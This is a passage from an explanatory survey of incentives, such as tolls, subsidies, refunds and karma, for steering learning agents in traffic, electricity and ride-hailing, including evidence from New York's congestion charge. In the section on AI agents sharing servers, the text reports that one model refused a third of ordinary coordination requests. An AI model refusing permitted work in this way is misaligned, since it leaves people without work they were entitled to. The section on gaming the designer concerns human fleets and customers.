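Later papers drop the assumption that the designer knows the agents' payoffs. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the designer infers them from how agents respond to payments. The paper also shows that, with some no-regret agents, no designer can gain more in the long run, after subtracting payments, than it would from the best plan that tells each agent what to do and what it will be paid. The plan must leave no agent better off disobeying.

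Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study a designer who sees only the outcome of each round and both pays the agents and recommends actions to them. Over T rounds, the distance from the best outcome that such recommendations can sustain shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), and the average payment as T^(−1/8). Halving the bound on the average payment therefore takes 256 times as many rounds.

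The method assumes that agents learn separately under each label the designer attaches to a round. A driver would have to treat "green" days and "blue" days as different games and, on the next green day, resume learning exactly where she left off. The number of rounds needed to learn the game also grows with the number of joint actions, meaning combinations of the agents' choices. Ten drivers choosing between two zones have 1,024 possible joint actions, and 100 drivers have about 10^30. No method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

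In a large fleet, the number of drivers in each zone usually matters, not their identities. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the mean-field approximation to steer such populations when both the rewards and the way actions change the state are unknown. Both the total gap from the desired behaviour and the total payment beyond what is needed to keep the target stable grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The method allows the crowd to affect an agent's reward but not its movements, so it would not cover a city where extra taxis slow one another down.

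A designer that takes part in the game might not need payments. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies when one player can guide the others just by changing its own strategy, as a platform that owns some cars might do.

### AI agents that all make the same choice

Agents can also waste a resource because they are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents each had one job to finish and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. A had just recovered from a failure, and the delayed status report still listed it as down. But all the agents saw a record of a successful request to A, and they knew that a recovered server stays up. They could not communicate.

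Sending seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. Agents choosing independently could average at most 7.40 jobs, by choosing A about 74% of the time. Four of the five models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5) sent nearly every request to A, which left B idle and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and averaged 4.88 jobs.

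All nine agents choosing A is not an equilibrium, because each has a 6 in 9 chance of finishing its job there but would be certain to finish if it alone switched to B. The agents tended to make the same choice because they had identical instructions and could not see one another's choices. Telling Haiku and Luna that nine agents were competing did not fix this. A bonus for using B could make things worse if all nine agents responded to it, because B would then complete only two jobs.

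The researchers then added a number to each agent's instructions without explaining its purpose. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in another each had a different one. Both conditions used the same set of numbers overall. The table gives the average number of jobs completed across 24 groups.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
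| Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Haiku | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to server A when each group shared a number, and 158 when the numbers differed. These totals are almost equal, but with a shared number whole groups moved together and overloaded one server or the other. As with the two roads, the waste can't be measured from the average share.

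Haiku needed an explicit rule. When agents with numbers below 0.22 had to use B and the rest had to use A, both Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because chance determined how many agents drew a low number. A dispatcher that assigned agents to servers directly could complete eight jobs every time. Opus refused a third of the requests that included a number, so designers should test adding numbers on the model they plan to use.

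Making the same choice isn't always wasteful. When only six jobs were left, or when agents had a second chance to send them, Haiku still sent everything to A and lost nothing. Designers therefore need to compare the likely demand on each resource with its capacity before trying to spread agents out.

### Tests for stability

A designer with a simulator should train the agents from several initial strategies under the same incentive. Some should be extreme, such as everyone on one road or nobody in the suburb, because the same system can have both a stable equilibrium and chaos, and runs that start near the equilibrium would miss the chaos. Random starting points also help, but the designer needs many of them. If one starting point in ten leads to a bad outcome, ten random restarts have a 35% chance of missing it, and thirty have a 4% chance. For each run, the designer should record the day-to-day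 variance as well as the average.

The second test is to change the incentive slightly and then undo the change. If behaviour does not return to where it was, there are several equilibria. For example, the two drivers in the stag hunt may stay in the suburb after the bonus that brought them there ends. If a live system keeps swinging, the designer can hold the incentive constant for a while. If the swings stop, the incentive was changing too fast, and the designer should use a smaller step or wait longer between updates.

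The third test is to vary the learning rates, since nobody knows exactly how fast real people adapt. The incentive should still work in simulation if the agents learn half as fast or twice as fast as expected, and if demand grows. On a live road, the response to a small disturbance roughly shows the safety margin. Suppose an accident pushes the share of traffic on one of two identical roads to 55%, and the next day, with the accident cleared, the share is 47.5%. The deviation from an even split has gone from +5 points to −2.5, a factor of −0.5. In the two-road model this means that a is 6, so traffic would swing indefinitely if demand rose by more than a third.

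## What incentives cost and who bears the cost

An incentive that keeps a system stable can still cost more than it saves, or help some people at the expense of others. To judge this, a designer has to separate real costs from transfers. A real cost uses up resources, such as drivers' time in traffic, the computing used to search for tolls, or the cameras and staff needed to collect them. A transfer, such as a toll or a subsidy, moves money from one party to another. Transfers cancel out across the whole system, but a toll is still a cost to the driver who pays it.

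Administrative costs can use up much of the gain. *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma* (2026) compares simulated rules for switching tolls on. The rule that removed the most delay saved 377.7 hours, but its net saving after costs was only $539.60, about $1.43 per hour of delay removed.

### Pigou's roads with tolls, refunds and subsidies

A toll of 0.5 on Pigou's narrow road cuts the average travel time from 1 to 0.75, but each driver's travel time and toll still add up to 1 because the planner collects the whole gain of 0.25. If the planner returns this money in equal shares, each driver's total falls to 0.75.

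A subsidy of 0.5 for using the wide road gives the same traffic, because drivers respond only to the difference in cost between the two roads. Each driver then bears a cost of 0.5, but the planner has to pay 0.25.

| Scheme | Average travel time | Cost to each driver | Planner's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toll of 0.5 on the narrow road | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| The same toll with an equal refund | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
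| Subsidy of 0.5 on the wide road | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Toll of 0.25 on the narrow road and subsidy of 0.25 on the wide one | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last scheme is equivalent to the toll with an equal refund, but it may be easier to run because the planner doesn't have to pay out refunds.

*How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) proves that drivers never gain from unrefunded marginal-cost tolls when each road's delay is a linear function of its traffic and all drivers share the same origin and destination. If a road with traffic x has delay a·x + b, its toll is a·x, so each driver bears 2a·x + b in time and money. This equals the road's delay with twice the traffic and no toll. Drivers who pay the tolls are therefore as badly off as if all traffic had doubled without tolls, and the equilibrium cost of a trip never falls as traffic grows.

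Some tolls can help drivers even without a refund. In Braess's network, marginal-cost tolls of 0.5 on each of the two congestible legs empty the harmful link and shorten every trip from 2 to 1.5, but each driver pays 0.5, so travel time plus toll is still 2. A toll of 0.5 on the link itself also empties it, and since nobody then pays the toll, each driver's total falls to 1.5. Cole and colleagues proved that when the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic, unrefunded tolls can never leave drivers better off than closing roads can.

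### When the number of trips can change

So far, the same people travel whatever a trip costs. Suppose instead that there are twice as many potential travellers, who value their trips at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that each travels only if the trip is worth more to them than it costs. Without an incentive, a trip costs 1, so half of them travel and traffic is the same as before.

| Scheme | Trips | Value of trips minus travel time |
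|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 1 | 0.5 |
| Toll of 0.5, refund shared by everyone, travelling or not | 1 | 0.75 |
| Toll of 0.5, refund shared by those who travel | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| Subsidy of 0.5 on the wide road | 1.5 | 0.625 |

A refund that people get only if they travel is partly a subsidy for travelling. It attracts more drivers who spend an hour on the wide road for trips worth less than an hour to them, which cancels half of the gain from better routing. It also costs the planner 0.5 instead of 0.25, because twice as many people claim it.

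Tolls can also discourage travel. If the narrow road were the only road, a toll could not change anyone's route, and with fixed demand it would only transfer money. With these travellers, the best toll is 0.67, which keeps a third of the drivers at home and raises the net value from 0.5 to 0.67. After an equal refund of 0.22 to everyone, the remaining drivers each bear 1.11 instead of 1. Most of the gain goes to people who seldom or never drive.

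### Budgets and payment penalties

A designer with a small budget can often get much of the benefit. On Pigou's roads with fixed demand, a subsidy of s on the wide road moves a share s of drivers there, which saves s − s² in travel time and costs s².

| Subsidy | Cost to the planner | Travel time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

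A hard budget of 0.04 therefore achieves 64% of the possible saving in travel time for 16% of what the full saving would cost. A payment penalty has a similar effect. If the designer minimizes travel time plus λ times the money paid out, the best subsidy is 1/(2(1 + λ)). With λ = 1 this is 0.25, which reduces travel time by 0.19 and costs 0.06 in payments.

The same penalty can make a designer set tolls too high, because it counts money collected as a gain. On two identical roads whose travel times equal their shares of the traffic, drivers already split optimally without a toll. With λ = 1, the designer scores best with a toll of 0.25 on one road, which collects 0.09 and lengthens the average trip from 0.5 to 0.53. A designer who only wants to avoid a deficit should penalise net spending only when it is above zero.

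Public opposition can also limit an incentive. The economist William Vickrey first proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, and the city began tolling drivers in Manhattan in January 2025. According to *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025), the peak toll started at $9 instead of the planned $15, and even $15 was a conservative estimate of the toll needed to eliminate congestion.

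Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, calculated how much tolls and subsidies can achieve when each is capped at a fraction β of the road's delay. When delay rises linearly with traffic, the best tolls guarantee a price of anarchy of 4/(3 + 2β − β²). The best subsidies guarantee the same expression with β/(1 − β) in place of β.

| Largest incentive, as a share of delay | Price of anarchy with tolls | Price of anarchy with subsidies |
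|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| 40% | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When each payment is capped as a share of the delay, subsidies do better than tolls. Multiplying the cost of every route by the same number changes nobody's choice, so a toll that doubles the cost of one road has the same effect as a subsidy that halves the cost of the other. The subsidy is the smaller share of the delay. However, the cap doesn't limit the planner's deficit, and a planner with no money can charge tolls but not pay subsidies.

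Tolls also work better than subsidies when drivers differ in how strongly they respond to money. Ferguson and colleagues give a network where selfish routing makes total travel time 1.47 times the optimum. If all drivers were alike, either a toll or a subsidy would remove this inefficiency. When half the drivers are four times as sensitive to money as the rest, the ratio is 1.04 with the toll and 1.32 with the subsidy. A very large toll can remove the effect of these differences, because it outweighs travel time and everyone takes the route with the lowest toll. Drivers would pay enormous sums, so this is practical only if they get the money back.

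Some incentives pay for themselves. Kadem, Ameli and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach*, trained a simulated transport authority to offer public transport incentives that varied by place and time. Over a three-hour morning peak, commuters' costs fell by about 20%, emissions fell by about 10%, and public transport profits nearly doubled. Steering agents to an equilibrium is less likely to pay for itself, since the total payment may have to keep growing even as the average payment per round shrinks.

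### The case for tolls and the fairness objection

The economic case for tolls is that they replace time lost in queues, which benefits nobody, with payments that someone can use. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) cites an estimate that congestion costs about $20 billion a year in Manhattan's business district, where average peak speeds are below seven miles an hour.

Drivers may never receive the revenue a toll raises. In the simulated toll on New York's taxis, for example, the average driver's return fell by about 5%. *A Price to Enter* (2025), which studies New York's toll, notes that who pays and who benefits depends on how the charge is designed and how the revenue is used. It also reports that public acceptance of Stockholm's charge rose once people could see the results.

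The fairness objection is that tolls give the fast road to people who can afford it. Gemici, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2018), in *Wealth Inequality and the Price of Anarchy*, analyze this for Pigou's roads. Suppose incomes range evenly from 0 to 2 and each driver values an hour of travel at her income. Without a toll, everyone spends an hour on the narrow road. A toll of 0.5 moves the poorest half to the wide road, where they still spend an hour, so they gain nothing. A driver with an income of 2 pays 0.5 to save half an hour, which is worth 1 to her.

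Gemici and colleagues proved that if everyone makes the same trip, any set of unrefunded tolls increases inequality. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has everything. In one example, the untolled trip costs each driver a tenth of her income, and tolls raise the coefficient from 0.333 to 0.338. The proof does not cover networks with several origins and destinations, where inequality can fall if the rich and the poor use different roads and only the rich pay tolls.

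The best reply to this objection is to refund the toll revenue. Refunding 0.25 to each of these drivers leaves them all better off than before the toll and lowers the coefficient to 0.329. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) extends this to networks where drivers have different trips, incomes and values of time. It proves that a planner can always choose tolls and refunds that lower the total cost of travel, leave every group better off and do not increase inequality, with refunds equal in total to the toll revenue. Drivers in the same group get the same refund whatever route they take, so refunds need not distort their choice of route.

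However, the planner has to know each group's income, value of time, origin and destination, so Jalota and colleagues describe their results as a theoretical limit. A refund also doesn't change who gets the fast road. If the planner values time by what drivers would pay to save it, the best toll on Pigou's roads rises to 0.67 and puts the poorest 58% of drivers on the slow road, instead of the poorest half.

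Equity targets can also measure the wrong thing. *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma* tests a quota that raises the share of tolls in residential zones from about 1% to 6.9% and lowers the return by 5%. Residents may get quieter streets, but a zone's share of tolls does not show who pays them or who saves time.

### Refunds on electricity bills

Equal refunds work on Pigou's roads because every driver can use the free road, but a household that cannot shift its electricity use has no such alternative. Suppose two homes each use 6 units of power in the evening and 4 at night, at the same price. The utility then adds 0.10 to the evening price and takes 0.05 off the night price. The first home cannot shift its use, so its bill rises by 0.40. The second has an electric car and moves 4 units to the night, so its bill falls by 0.20. The utility collects an extra 0.20 overall. If it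 refunds this equally, the first home still pays 0.30 more than before.

The utility can instead credit each home with 0.40, the extra charge on its old pattern of use. The first home then pays the same as before, and the second saves 0.60. The credits leave the utility 0.60 short, but it can cover this if it saves 0.15 (the difference between the two price changes) in generation and wires on each unit of use that homes shift. The credit must depend only on past use, or homes will use more power in the evening to increase it.

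### Paying with karma

Refunds compensate people who cannot afford the fast road, but money still decides who uses it. Elokda and colleagues propose a separate currency called karma, which people cannot buy or sell. Drivers bid karma to enter a priority lane, and the highest bidders get in until the lane is full. At the end of the day, the system divides the karma they spent among all drivers. A driver who stays out of the priority lane on an ordinary day therefore has more karma to bid when a trip is urgent, such as on the morning of a job interview.

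*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) compares karma with the best toll for a fast lane in a simulated commute, where 9,000 drivers pass through a bottleneck. The fast lane has a fifth of the bottleneck's capacity. A fifth of the drivers have high incomes and value time six times as much as the rest.

| Average queue, in minutes | Low-income drivers | High-income drivers | All drivers |
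|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Best toll on the fast lane | 37.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Karma | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The toll and karma both cut the average queue by 20%, but only high-income drivers benefit from the toll. Whether karma is as efficient as the toll depends on how the planner compares people's time. If a minute counts the same for everyone, they are equally efficient. If a high-income driver's minute counts six times as much, the toll cuts the weighted queue from 75 to 30, while karma cuts it only to 60. Elokda and colleagues reject this weighting. They compare each driver's urgency with her own average, so a higher income does not make her time count for more.

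The toll in this comparison also has no refund. A refund would give low-income drivers money, but not access to the fast lane. Drivers' urgency never changes in this example, so karma can only spread access evenly. Karma can help more when urgency varies from day to day. In another simulation, four groups valued time equally on average, but some had a few very urgent days. Under the toll, the group whose urgency never changed did not use the fast lane and gained nothing. Under karma, all four groups gained, and those with rare but very urgent days gained most.

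Karma also has practical problems. Commuters who travel when the road is empty never need to bid, and in one simulation a group of 2% who did this tended to collect all the karma in the system. The researchers suggest a cap on each person's balance. Drivers may also find bidding harder to understand than a posted toll.

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the idea on 400 people recruited online, who played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. In each round, the computer paired players at random and told each one privately how urgent her need was. The higher bidder won points equal to her urgency and gave up the karma she had bid, which was shared among the group. About 90% of players did better than they would have if the winners had been picked at random, and most of the others had stopped taking part. The gains were smaller than theory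 predicted, mainly because people bid too much when their need was low. The experiment did not compare karma with money.

Food banks in the United States already use a similar system to bid "shares" for donated food. Like commuters, they need the resource repeatedly, so they have a reason to save, whereas a visitor who drives into a city once a year does not.

Other schemes without money change who goes first. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) studies automated intersections where incentives based on cars' timestamps make a route more or less attractive, as a toll or subsidy would. A planner using such a scheme has to check whether it only changes the order of cars or makes some of them wait longer for no one's benefit. Cole and colleagues point out that delay used as a charge cannot be refunded, unlike a toll.

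### Commuters who learn at different speeds

People can also gain or lose depending on how quickly they adapt. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated 200 commuters, split evenly between two starting points, who learned routes by trial and error. They ran each setting 40 times, with 10,000 steps per run. They kept the average learning rate at 0.2 but varied the ratio of the two groups' rates from 5:1 (0.33 and 0.07) to 1:5.

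The first network was a version of Braess's with two starting points. When both groups learned at the same speed, their travel times stayed nearly equal. When the speeds differed, the faster learners had shorter trips after the new link opened and kept this advantage to the end of the run. Total travel time was about the same in both cases, so a planner who tracked only the total would have missed the difference.

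The second network was a simplified Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling to the centre from the west and east. The table gives the equilibrium for fully informed commuters, where selfish choices are already optimal.

| Stage of the metro | Total travel cost | Gap between west and east |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
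| With a hypothetical link from the west to Amstel station | 6,648 | 4.5 |

In theory, each extension improves both efficiency and fairness, but the results were less reliable with learning commuters. After the North–South line opened, total cost eventually reached its optimum, but the western group had longer trips than predicted at equilibrium if the eastern group learned faster. With the last link, some combinations of learning speeds never reached the optimum.

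Michailidis and colleagues treat learning speed as a proxy for wealth, citing evidence that richer people explore more and tolerate more risk. But they had both groups explore at the same rate and varied only how strongly each commuter reacted to new experience, so the link to income is an assumption. They studied new routes, not tolls, but a toll that changes every few minutes probably raises the same problem, because it favours drivers whose navigation software follows it. They suggest phasing in changes and giving slower groups targeted information. A designer can test both in a simulator by giving groups different learning rates and recording each group's travel time.

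## Checking a learned incentive before and after it goes live

A simulated gain, including one found in a test with different learning rates, holds only for people who respond as the simulated agents do. Before launch, the designer can at least find out which assumptions about those agents the gain depends on.

### Four checks in the simulator

The first check is how strongly people respond to money. A flat toll of 0.5 is best on Pigou's narrow road if drivers treat one unit of toll as an hour. If they treat a unit as half an hour, three quarters of them stay on the narrow road, and the toll still achieves 75% of the possible saving. If they treat a unit as two hours, nobody uses the narrow road and the toll saves nothing. A toll that follows the measured externality achieves 89% of the possible saving in both cases. A designer who is unsure of the response therefore has good reason to keep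 adjusting the toll after launch.

The second check is whether the chosen price lies outside the range of the evidence. Shou and Di found their $5.10 taxi toll after testing few tolls below $4 or above about $6, so their model provides little evidence about a $9 toll. Their assumption about how demand responds to fares comes from a 1999 study. It implies that adding a $5.10 toll to a $10 fare, a 51% increase, removes about 11% of requests. Riders may respond quite differently to such a large increase.

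The third check is whether the simulator leaves out choices that real drivers have. If simulated drivers must all drive, those who avoid a tolled zone have to go around it, and the simulator exaggerates traffic on the roads outside. The designer should add options such as staying at home, leaving earlier or taking a train, even with rough guesses about their appeal. If the best toll then changes a lot, the designer needs data on those choices before launch.

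The fourth check is whether the incentive still works on less careful agents. In Shou and Di's example with two drivers, the $1.10 deduction makes the smaller fare worth only five cents more than competing for the larger one. Learning software responds to that difference, but a tired driver may not notice it. If drivers ignore differences below 50 cents, the platform has to deduct $2 to get one of them to take the smaller fare.

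### New York's congestion charge

New York has charged drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 5, 2025. The toll for most cars is $9 a day during peak hours and 75% less at night. Passengers pay $0.75 for each taxi trip to, from, within or through the zone, and $1.50 for each ride-hailing trip. Officials set these amounts, so the charge is evidence of how people respond to a toll, not of how well an algorithm chooses one.

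*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Maps data to estimate the effect of New York's congestion charge on traffic speeds. It compared New York with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other large US cities whose speeds followed New York's before the charge began, and took the gap that opened afterwards as the effect. In the first version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), average speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour, or 18%. But speeds also rose in most other cities that winter, and comparison with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore reduced the estimate to 15%.

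The revised estimate is 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, which is consistent with some drivers coming back once they learned the roads were faster. A designer who judged the charge after two months would have overestimated its lasting effect by half.

Changes in traffic speed are hard to interpret without a comparison group. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the city's measure of yellow taxi speeds had fallen, while the state's before-and-after figures had risen. Both can be correct, because neither shows how fast traffic would have moved without the charge.

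Trips outside the zone also became faster, although their drivers pay nothing.

| Car trips | Rise in average speed | Pay the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Into the zone | 3.7% | Yes |
| Out of the zone | 6.2% | No |
| Within the zone | 4.0% | No |
| Entirely outside the zone | 0.4% to 1.9% | No |

Drivers heading for the zone also use roads outside it, so when some of them stop driving, traffic on those roads eases too. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads outside the zone where at least 80% of drivers had been travelling to or from it. The first version found that roads in the Bronx became 2.5% slower, but the revision finds little evidence of slowdowns anywhere.

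These small gains account for most of the benefit to drivers. In draft slides for *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues value an hour of travel at $40 and do not count what the city does with the revenue.

| Each day, private cars only | Trips | Hours saved | Drivers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that pay | 274,000 | 12,780 | −$1.7 million |
| Trips that do not pay | 27.3 million | 89,930 | +$3.6 million |

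The average paying driver saves 2.8 minutes for $7.90, which is worthwhile only for someone who values their time at $169 an hour or more. The average driver who does not pay saves about 12 seconds. The total therefore depends on measuring tiny changes accurately across millions of trips, so it is less certain than the rise in speed inside the zone.

A simulator used to design tolls would have left out most of the benefit to drivers in New York if it kept trip times fixed, as Shou and Di's does.

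### Ambulances and air quality

Using about 1.6 million emergency calls, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* that ambulance travel times near the toll zone's boundary fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5% to 6%. Few toll designers would include this effect in their score.

The fire department began requiring ambulances to take patients to the nearest hospital at about the same time as the charge began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared how calls just south and just north of 60th Street changed after the charge began. The hospital rule should have affected both sides alike, so the change in the gap between them reflects the charge. The estimate applies to streets near the boundary and may not hold deeper in the zone. If the charge also sped up traffic just north of the line, the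 true gain is larger than the estimate.

Environmental assessments of New York's congestion pricing projected dirtier air along outer highways such as the Cross Bronx Expressway, as trucks went around Manhattan. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) reports that the city's health department found no such increase in the first year. NYU Tandon's *Has New York’s congestion pricing reduced congestion?* reports that about 80,000 fewer vehicles enter the zone each day, and that a panellist said the early results matched the models. A model can therefore predict the tolled roads well and still be wrong about other roads, so a designer should check both.

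### Comparing the charge with the simulated taxi toll

Shou and Di's $5.10 toll and New York's $0.75 fee are charges for different things. The simulated toll applies each time a taxi enters the centre, even if it is empty. The real fee applies to each passenger trip, including trips within the zone, and an empty taxi pays nothing.

| A taxi's day | Simulated toll, $5.10 per entry | Actual fee, $0.75 per trip |
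|---|---|---|
| Enters once and makes 12 trips inside | $5.10 | $9.00 |
| Brings in 6 passengers and leaves empty each time | $30.60 | $4.50 |

The entry toll gives taxis a reason to stay in the centre, while the trip fee does not discourage empty cruising. The simulation also used data from 2014, before ride-hailing became widespread, and covered only taxis. It therefore does not show that New York's taxi fee is too low, and the rise in speed there does not confirm the simulation.

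*Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (Ostrovsky and Yang, 2025) makes a better argument about the fee. Officials divided the $9 daily car charge by 12, the average number of trips a taxi makes in the zone, to get $0.75 per trip. But a commuter who drives in and out pays $4.50 per trip, six times as much. Taxis and ride-hailing cars make up about half of the traffic in the zone and private cars only about a third, so Ostrovsky and Yang expected little relief inside it. The later 11% estimate suggests they were too pessimistic, although speeds in miles an hour rose more on the main approach roads than in the zone.

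To test a simulator like Shou and Di's fairly, researchers could update its data to 2024, add the actual fees, and compare its predictions with what taxis did in 2025. Even a perfect match would validate it at only one price level. The car charge should rise from $9 to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, which will show whether the model also works at higher prices.

### When agents game the designer

People exploit fixed rules too. Ostrovsky and Yang point out that a delivery van can enter New York's congestion zone just before 5 a.m., pay the night rate and drive around all day. But a designer who learns from behaviour gives people another reason to misbehave, because what they do today determines the price they face tomorrow.

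Suppose the city from the earlier example raises its bridge toll from 2 to 3, which would normally cut traffic from 800 cars an hour to 700. A delivery company keeps an extra 50 vans off the bridge during the trial, so the city counts 650. The city concludes that each unit of toll deters 150 cars instead of 100, and sets the next toll at 4 instead of 5. The company loses one round of crossings for 50 vans, then saves 1 on every crossing until the city corrects the toll. A single driver doing the same would lower the next toll by only 0.03, so the danger comes from large fleets and drivers who coordinate.

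Electricity customers who are paid to cut their use can also inflate the estimate of their normal use. The Rumford paper mill in Maine normally generated much of its own power. It ran its generators at reduced output while the grid operator measured its usual purchases, then collected payments for "reductions" that came from running the generators normally again. In 2013, the company agreed to a $10 million penalty in a settlement with the US energy regulator.

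Drivers have also coordinated to raise fares. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told a local television station that they switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The apparent shortage caused the software to raise fares, and the drivers then logged back on. An algorithm trained on data from such evenings could learn to offer permanent bonuses at the airport.

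A designer can reduce the reward for these tricks by setting each fleet's price using only the responses of other drivers, so that a fleet cannot change its own price. For electricity, the designer can estimate normal use from a randomly chosen group that receives no payment, instead of from the customer's own past use. The designer can also keep trial dates secret and look for customers whose behaviour changes just before a measurement begins. None of these steps stops a large group of drivers acting together.

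### Paying drivers to change their trips

Few field experiments have tested payments for changing routes. The closest is a study in Bangalore, described in a policy brief (International Growth Centre, 2018). The researcher gave almost 500 commuters each a virtual account with money in it and deducted charges automatically, using location data from their phones. Participants received whatever was left at the end of each week, so they were in effect paid for avoiding charges.

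Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, tested two charges on commuters in Bangalore. One rose with distance and with how close to the peak the commuter set off. The other was a flat fee for driving through a small area on the commuter's usual route, chosen so that a longer free route was available. Kreindler used the responses to estimate how much commuters value their time and how flexible their schedules are. He then simulated the best charges for the city and found that they would reduce travel times only slightly, mainly because each extra car in Bangalore adds a moderate and steady delay. Cook and colleagues attribute New York's larger gains to roads where removing a few cars raises speeds sharply. A designer therefore has to measure how delay changes with traffic as well as how drivers respond.

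*Smartphone Travel Incentives Study* (Papayannoulis, Clemon and colleagues, 2024), a US government study, shows how hard it is to find out what payment people would accept. It asked app users to name the lowest payment for which they would travel at another time or leave the car at home. The study used a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, in which the system draws a random price and the user wins if that price is at least as high as her bid. She receives the drawn price, not her bid, so she cannot gain by overstating what she needs.

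In practice, few people bid, some bids contradicted one another, and winners failed to take the trips they had promised. The researchers learned very few true values. They also note that many earlier programmes paid people for trips they would have taken anyway. An incentive designer who asks people for their preferences should therefore pay them only if they take the trip, and check their stated preferences against what they do.

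*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a larger experiment that used no payments. Google Maps steered drivers in ten US cities away from about 100 congested road segments per city, onto routes that took about as long. The change affected fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that received the extra traffic. The experiment shows that rerouting a few drivers helps, but it didn't measure how much they would need to be paid to accept a slower route.

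Lyft's bonuses are probably the closest thing to a learned incentive in daily use, since the software recalculates them from predictions of how drivers will respond. Some US highways have toll lanes whose price follows current traffic, but this doesn't require learning anything about drivers. No one seems to have published an evaluation of a live toll that a program found by training simulated drivers.

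### A staged rollout

Launching a learned incentive in stages, rather than across a whole city at once, makes it easier to separate its effect from other changes and limits the damage if the simulator was wrong.

| Stage | What the designer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Calculates the incentive every day from live data but does not apply it | How people respond |
| Alternating days | Switches the incentive on and off across the whole area | Habits that change slowly |
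| Long trial | Keeps it on for months and compares the area with similar ones | Other changes that affect only this area |

A shadow run is inexpensive and shows whether the software sets extreme prices or handles missing data badly. It also records normal behaviour before anyone has a reason to distort it.

Google used the second design for six months, turning its rerouting on one day and off the next. Switching whole cities avoids the problem Lyft had when drivers with and without a bonus competed for the same riders. But New York's gains shrank over several months as drivers adjusted, and a trial that switches every day cannot detect this. In electricity, a trial should also run long enough to include the days of highest demand, because a new peak at night may overload a transformer only on the coldest evenings.

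During the long trial, the designer should keep prices within the range already tested and widen that range in small steps. Small random price changes help keep the estimate of people's response up to date. The designer should also report results separately for roads outside the tolled area, for low-income users and for large fleets, since losses in any of them may not show in an average.

### Rules for stopping

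The designer should write the stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a stake in the result. Each rule needs a measure, a limit, an averaging period, and a named person who can act on it. The averaging period matters because daily data are noisy. If a bridge's traffic varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 cars an hour, a rule that stops the trial whenever the count is 40 above the forecast will raise a false alarm about once every 44 days. The same limit applied to a four-day average will almost never raise a false alarm, provided the days vary independently.

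Reasonable limits cover total spending, the longest delay on any road outside the zone and the largest daily change in price. The first version of Lyft's bonus system, which sometimes spent 15 times its budget, would have broken a spending limit within days. Safety limits, such as those on transformer load or ambulance times, should trigger as soon as they are exceeded, without waiting for readings to be averaged.

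Stopping can mean three different things:

- **Freeze the learning.** The current incentive stays in place but no longer changes. This is the right first step if prices and behaviour are swinging together, or if the designer suspects manipulation.
- **Go back.** The designer restores the last incentive that passed a trial. This suits a sudden rise in delays or costs.
- **Remove the incentive.** This is sometimes the riskiest choice, because everyone may return to the old peak at once. The designer should simulate it beforehand and usually phase the incentive out.

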